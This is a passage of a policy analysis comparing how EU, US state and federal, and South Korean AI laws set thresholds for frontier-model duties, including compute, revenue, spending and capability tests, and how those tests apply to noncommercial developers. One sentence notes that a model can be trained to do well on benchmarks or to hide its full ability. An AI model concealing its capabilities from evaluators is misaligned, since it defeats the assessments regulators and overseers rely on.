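Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, require access to a model for evaluation, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The AI Office says it prefers to try private compliance dialogues before using its formal powers. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fines under Article 101. This approach suits a cooperative institute with no compliance department, but outsiders learn little about what the AI Office has asked for.

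An order to withdraw an open model would not affect copies on private computers. The Commission might also have trouble collecting a fine from Ai2 or a Swiss university, because American and Swiss courts have no general duty to enforce EU administrative fines. A university in the EU would not have this protection.

### The Commission's own frontier model

A model sponsored by the Commission may be the first publicly supported European model to cross the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The winner would get time on public supercomputers to train an open model with a capacity of at least 400 billion parameters (EuroHPC JU, 2026). An earlier EU competition required only 30 billion, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. A dense 30-billion-parameter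 model would have needed about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Petryszyn (2026), in *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*, names Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large nonprofit research organisation, as its partner.

The compute depends heavily on the token count and the number of active parameters, neither of which seems to be public. The call encouraged mixture-of-experts designs, so the active parameters are the ones to count. The table gives the compute for a model with 400 billion total parameters.

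| Active parameters | With 15 trillion tokens | With 30 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 83 trillion |
| 40 billion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 42 trillion |
| 100 billion | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 17 trillion |
| 400 billion (dense) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 4.2 trillion |

The computing prize allows a second estimate. aicentral, in *Sovereign Compute*, puts it at up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for one year. EuroHPC's main machines together have very roughly the power of 40,000 H100 chips, so the prize would be worth about 1,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, a year of use gives

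1,000 × 10^15 × (3.15 × 10^7) × 0.4 = 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

At the 21% implied by the Apertus estimate, the total would be 6.6 × 10^24. The prize therefore provides about as much compute as the threshold, and a well-run project could end up on either side of it. A dense 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need almost three times the higher figure, so EUROPA will probably use a sparse design unless Domyn adds its own computing power.

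If the model crosses 10^25, its sponsors will struggle to argue that it is an exception. The European Commission announced that EUROPA's model would be "designed to perform at the forefront of global AI capabilities", which is close to the legal definition of high-impact capabilities, so the consortium could contest the presumption only by admitting that it had missed its goal. It may well miss that goal, since the French company Mistral has already announced an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, two and a half times EUROPA's minimum (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*).

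As the coordinator, Domyn would probably be the provider, and it was also an early signatory of the code. Fraunhofer could contribute much of the research without having any Article 55 duties. If the partners released the model in the consortium's name, the consortium might be the provider instead, and the partners would need to agree on who would pay for evaluations or a fine. The competition's terms, as summarised by Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, required full alignment with the AI Act but opened participation to "industrial players", which helps explain why a company leads the project.

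The Commission has a conflict of interest. It chose the project, promised it computing time and praised the expected result, and its AI Office would decide whether the safety work was good enough. A strict decision could delay a flagship of EU industrial policy. The AI Office could reduce suspicion of bias by publishing its reasons or having outside experts evaluate the model.

OpenEuroLLM, another EU-funded project, would put a university in Domyn's position if it trained a large enough model. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, in which universities, companies and computing centres are developing fully open models for European languages. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold if trained on about 17 trillion tokens. Charles University would then probably be the provider, responsible for evaluating a model built by partners in several countries.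 The grant agreement for such a project should ideally name the provider and set aside money for safety work, since research grants rarely leave much to spend after the model is finished.

### Whether to move the line

The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament. Under Article 51, it must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when needed to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes 10^25 as an "initial" threshold that the Commission is expected to adjust and supplement with benchmarks. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original number.

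The main argument for raising the threshold is that 10^25 FLOP no longer identifies the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) stated that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. By 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold, and the largest training runs now exceed it more than tenfold. If public projects cross it in the next few years, many will be notifying the Commission about models far behind the leading ones. Each project will then have to prove that its model is not among the most advanced or carry out the full set of duties.

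Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match the American laws and put every known noncommercial model, and almost certainly EUROPA's, below it. The main risk is that, as algorithms improve, a higher threshold could release developers from duties just as their models become more dangerous. Benchmarks would distinguish Olmo 3 from Apertus, which compute ranks in the wrong order of capability. However, developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark or hide its full ability.

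Changing the number would not fix a deeper problem, which is that the act compares each model with the most advanced ones of its time. Suppose a university releases a model in 2029 that matches all the capabilities of the best 2026 models, including the dangerous ones. If the leading companies have moved well beyond that level, the university could rebut the presumption, since the guidelines rule out any fixed level of capability. The Commission's 2024 answers justify this on the grounds that society may adapt to more advanced models over time. That may hold for software flaws, which defenders can find and repair with the same tools attackers use. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a capability that is dangerous in 2026 may be just as dangerous in 2029, and publishing the weights would give it to many more people.

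## Proposals to cover well-funded developers that have little revenue

SB 53 aims its heavier duties at "well-resourced" developers but measures their resources by revenue. An institute that spends down an endowment, or a start-up that lives on its investors' money, can train a frontier model and stay in the lower tier. California has a procedure for reconsidering this. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider:

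- thresholds in federal law and international standards, aligning with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow;
- comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government;
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them;
- how simple the test is to apply;
- whether outsiders can verify the result.

Revenue is a fairly practical threshold. It is a single number, and a developer knows last year's figure before it starts training. Outsiders can check it for most American nonprofits, including private universities, because their tax returns are public, but they usually can't check it for a privately held start-up.

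The California Department of Technology accepted comments on each of the three definitions through an online form until 1 June 2026. Its privacy notice allows it to publish the responses under the senders' names, but it does not appear to have done so. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of agency reports, listed the January deadline but no filed report.

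The department can only recommend changes, so any change needs a new statute. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a guard against "scope creep", because more developers will exceed 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. But the department may also recommend a broader definition, such as one that counts cash reserves.

Bommasani and colleagues, whose California Report shaped SB 53, sorted possible thresholds into four groups: properties of the developer, such as headcount; costs, such as compute; properties of the model, such as evaluation results; and the model's impact, such as its number of users. They preferred compute to company size as a first filter, and found evaluation results and observed impact promising but hard to use in practice. Impact would be an especially poor test for open models, because it can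 be observed only after the weights are public.

The three developers from the California example are useful for comparing the alternatives. The university takes in $9 billion a year, the institute receives $150 million a year in grants, and the start-up has raised $2 billion but has no sales. Each spends $120 million training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

### Spending on AI

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI law should regulate organisations instead of individual models. A developer's internal research and use of unreleased models can create risks that a rule about one training run may not cover. They suggested using spending on AI research and development to identify which organisations to regulate.

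The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains a test of this kind. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but has three tiers.

| Tier | Gross revenues over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 72 hours |
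| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The university, which California puts in its upper tier, would drop to the lowest tier of the federal bill. Its revenue is far above $50 million, but it would have to spend another $880 million on AI within three years, or about $293 million a year, to become a large developer. The bill counts spending on all AI development, not just frontier models, so medical imaging and robotics projects would count toward the total. A university with a very large research budget could conceivably spend that much, but the institute could not, because its entire income over 36 months is $450 million.

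The start-up more closely resembles the developer that critics of revenue tests have in mind. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary cross-posted from the Canary Institute, welcomes the bill for closing the "Ilya loophole". The name refers to Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, which the commentary values at $32 billion. An earlier federal draft relied on revenue alone, so it would have let such a company train frontier models without any obligations under the law.

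The bill only partly closes the loophole. The start-up would have to file reports as soon as it began training, but a developer enters the large tier only if it meets both a revenue and a spending threshold. The start-up could spend its whole $2 billion and still avoid the framework and the audit if its revenue stayed at or below $50 million. Interest on its cash might put it over that limit, since an average balance of $1 billion earns $120 million in three years at 4%, but the bill does not define "gross revenues" clearly enough to settle whether interest counts.

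Noncommercial developers raise other difficulties. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", so free time on a government supercomputer might not count. New York's June 2025 bill had the same problem. Spending on security and evaluation does count, so paying for more safety tests moves a developer closer to the upper tier. The definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary. Taken literally, it would let a foundation that directly controlled a rich company leave out that company's money, though this is probably a drafting mistake.

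A test based on spending alone would cover the start-up once it had spent $1 billion. If the threshold were $100 million over 36 months, the test would cover all three developers after a single training run.

### Total funding and assets

A funding test would count all the money a developer receives, including sales, gifts, grants, state appropriations and investment. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "well-resourced", and regulators would not have to decide whether donations are revenue. A threshold of $500 million over 36 months would cover the university, and also the start-up if it raised its money in that period. The institute would not be covered because its funding would be $50 million below the threshold.

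An asset test would measure what a developer owns. It would cover an institute with a large endowment even in a year when it received few gifts, which a funding test might not. But a start-up that spent most of its money on training could fall below the threshold just as it finished a powerful model. A law could prevent this by using the developer's highest asset total from the previous three years.

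Both tests overstate how much a university can spend on AI, since most of its money is tied to other purposes. Legislators could exclude money that the developer may not legally spend on AI, but an outsider would then have to read gift agreements to check the figure. That would conflict with California's preference for simple, verifiable definitions.

The finances of state institutes are even harder to assess. TII publishes little about its accounts, and Abu Dhabi's government could increase its budget at any time, so neither last year's funding nor this year's assets would be a good measure of what it could afford. For such an institute, the size of the training run may be the best available evidence of how much it can spend.

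### Compute alone

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the US Department of Energy before deployment. The penalty for not complying would be at least $1 million a day. The bill has no revenue threshold, so all three developers would have the same duties.

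The institute might find some of these duties easier to meet than a company would. The department could ask for code, training data and weights, which a fully open project plans to publish anyway but a company keeps as trade secrets. The daily penalty would threaten the institute much more than a company, because 150 days of it would equal a year of the institute's income.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on systems above a compute threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10^26 operations. The decree also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. A university model above the threshold could therefore be exempt if it did not use the most advanced technology.

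Revenue also affects enforcement under the Korean decree, because a foreign developer needs a local representative only if it passes one of several thresholds for total revenue, revenue from AI services or daily users in Korea. An institute that gives away its model weights could easily fall below all of them. ETH Zurich might pass the total-revenue threshold of 1 trillion won, very roughly $700 million, if its federal funding counted as revenue.

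### Measured capability, and who pays for the tests

Under a capability test, the three developers would have the same duties if their models performed equally well. A more capable model could bring more duties even if it took less compute to train. Someone would have to pay for measuring the models' capabilities.

If a serious evaluation of biological and cyber risks costs $1 million, it would add less than 1% to the cost of the $120 million training run, but more than a third to what Ai2 spent on training Olmo 3 32B. A capability test would therefore be affordable for developers above 10^26 operations but expensive for many below it. A law could reduce the burden by requiring cheap screening tests first and a full evaluation only for models with worrying results.

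Developers who pay for their own evaluations may look for a lenient evaluator, but if the government pays, taxpayers will subsidise the start-up with $2 billion. The government could instead test noncommercial models for free and charge companies. New York's planned centre at Binghamton University could do some of this testing, though the state would have to give it enough funding to do so.

The supply of qualified evaluators is another constraint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors do not yet exist and will take several years to build.

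The table shows which developers would have the heavier duties under each test.

| Test | Institute | University | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million a year | No | Yes | No |
| Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | No | Only with $880 million of other AI spending | Only if it reaches both figures |
| AI spending of at least $100 million over 36 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
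| Total funding above $500 million over 36 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compute above 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured capability | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

At current prices, a training run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million, so any developer that completes one has access to a great deal of money or computing time. That is a good reason to require a risk assessment from every such developer and to use financial tests only for duties with large continuing costs, such as yearly audits. This argument will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

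### The case against wider duties

Start-ups have made the cost argument most forcefully. Jeremy Kudon, head of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits in Illinois's SB 315 an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Most such firms are exempt because the audit duty applies only above $500 million in revenue. But the objection would matter for an institute if legislators replaced the revenue threshold with a lower one based on funding. A group of 30 researchers may have no compliance staff, and its grant may not allow it to hire any.

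A developer that can spend $120 million on one training run can probably spend another 1% of that on assessing the resulting model. There is a stronger case for exempting it from yearly audits, because it would have to keep paying for them after the grant for the model had run out.

Another objection is that the public could lose research that makes AI safer. EleutherAI and Ai2 publish intermediate versions of their models and the data behind them, so outsiders can study how an ability develops during training, which companies rarely allow. If legal risk led noncommercial developers to keep their weights private, the loss to researchers could outweigh the benefit of a few more risk reports.

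This is a serious objection to bans on release and to liability for what other people do with a model. It has less force against a duty to publish documents, since fully open developers already publish far more than any of the American laws require. Its force also depends on where the threshold is. Most of this research uses models trained with less than a tenth of the compute in the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so a law could cover models a hundred times larger without regulating the ones these researchers use.

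Opponents can also point out that the present risk is low, because no noncommercial developer appears to have trained a model of its own with even 10^25 operations. Wider duties would therefore address a problem that does not yet exist, but they would also place almost no burden on these developers today. Waiting is risky too, because legislators may need a year or more to pass a law, and a developer can publish a model in an afternoon.

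A court that accepted the free-speech objection could strike down a duty. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear that the First Amendment protects model weights, because no one can read billions of numbers as an argument. Still, a university that publishes weights alongside a paper could plausibly claim that a ban on release restricts scientific communication.

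Disclosure duties can also be challenged as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. *Congress moves at tech pace* predicts similar suits against the FRONTIER Act's transparency duties.

Courts are more lenient when the government requires a business to disclose plain facts about its products. A requirement to disclose a model's release date or supported languages is therefore easier to defend than a requirement to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk. Courts may also be less lenient when the developer is a nonprofit, because the relevant cases mostly concern commercial speech, and a free academic release may not be commercial. A regulator could reduce the legal risk by requiring the developer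 to test the model and submit the results confidentially, without making it publish an opinion.

Such a duty would also fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act. The act's transparency report includes risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but only large developers must have a framework. The institute could therefore release its model without testing it for catastrophic risk, as it could under SB 53. Meeting the duty would take one assessment before release, which would cost far less than a framework, an audit and quarterly reports.

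The size of the penalty also needs adjusting. California's main penalty does not apply to smaller developers, but the federal bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation on every frontier developer and count each day as a separate violation. If the institute published its report 30 days late, it could be fined up to $30 million, which is 20% of its annual income but only about 0.3% of the university's.

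Legislators could cap the total at a share of the developer's budget. At 0.5%, the limit would be $750,000 for the institute but $45 million for the university, most of whose budget is unrelated to AI. Basing the cap on the cost of the training run would avoid this. A 1% cap would then be $1.2 million for all three developers, which is more than the probable cost of an assessment but not enough to close the institute.

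### Published weights and foreign developers

Developers cannot recall published weights, whatever threshold a law uses. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's deployment after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

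For open models, the timing of a duty therefore matters more than the size of the fine. Like SB 53, the federal bill lets a developer publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, so an outsider who spots a problem in the report may already be too late. Requiring developers to file the report 30 days before releasing the weights would give regulators time to respond. It would also delay publication, and a university might challenge it as a restraint on speech.

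The bill treats publishing weights as a change in risk, since it gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new report. A developer that first offered a model through a website and later put the weights online would therefore have to report twice.

States may also struggle to enforce these laws against foreign developers. Suppose California's attorney general sued TII for releasing a frontier model without a report. As in New York, a court might lack jurisdiction over an institute that had only put a file online. TII could also claim immunity under the federal Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which protects foreign states and their agencies from most lawsuits. The main exception is for commercial activity. Courts decide whether an act is commercial by its nature, not its purpose, so TII could not win just by showing that it meant to advance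 science. It could still argue that a free release is not commercial.

Winning the case might achieve little, because courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's penalties. The attorney general would therefore need to find TII's property in the United States. ETH Zurich would be in a similar position, though it might comply anyway to protect its work with American universities.

Regulators have some indirect influence over noncommercial developers through American companies. Many of these developers publish through Hugging Face, which could remove a model at a regulator's request, although anyone could upload a copy elsewhere. TII trained Falcon 180B on chips rented from Amazon, and a cloud company could refuse to host another such run.

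The federal government has more influence than a state because it controls exports of advanced chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that month on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres. In principle, the department could attach safety conditions to chip exports to Abu Dhabi. An institute that needed the chips would have a stronger reason to meet those conditions than to pay a fine in California. The conditions would have little effect on a model it had already trained.

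### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress could replace the state thresholds but had not done so by early December. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones.

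The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 arguing that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order or policy statement does not repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court blocks or Congress overrides it.

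Political pressure can still stop a bill. Utah's HB 286, which used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

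Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, had a three-year preemption clause, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The FRONTIER Act dropped the time limit and narrowed the range of subjects covered. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt existing laws.

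In that form, the bill would free the rich university from its state duties to write a framework and, in Illinois, to hire an auditor, unless its AI spending reached $1 billion. The institute would face a penalty for the first time. Columbia would probably owe a federal transparency report for research that New York exempts, since the bill's definition of a frontier developer has no academic exception. California's whistleblower protection might survive, because it falls outside the three subjects that the bill reserves for federal law.

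The Institute for Security and Technology warns that enacting preemption before the evaluation methods exist could also leave states without their laws before a working federal system replaces them. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers at least a year to publish frameworks. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that nothing in the bill ties preemption to the federal duties, so the ban on state rules could remain even if a court struck down the transparency rules on free-speech grounds.

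On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect the public more than the federal act would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves her version's prospects in the House, but the president could still veto it.

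LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the original bill after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, Trahan will have to introduce the new version as a fresh bill.

A federal floor would also require someone to decide which law is more protective. SB 53 is stricter with the university because it requires a framework, while the July version of the federal bill is stricter with the institute because it would allow fines against it. If courts compared the laws duty by duty, the university could be subject to California's framework requirement and the institute to federal fines. If they compared each law as a whole, one set of duties would no longer apply. The federal definitions could also influence California's, since the Department of Technology must align its recommendations with them where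 SB 53's purposes allow.
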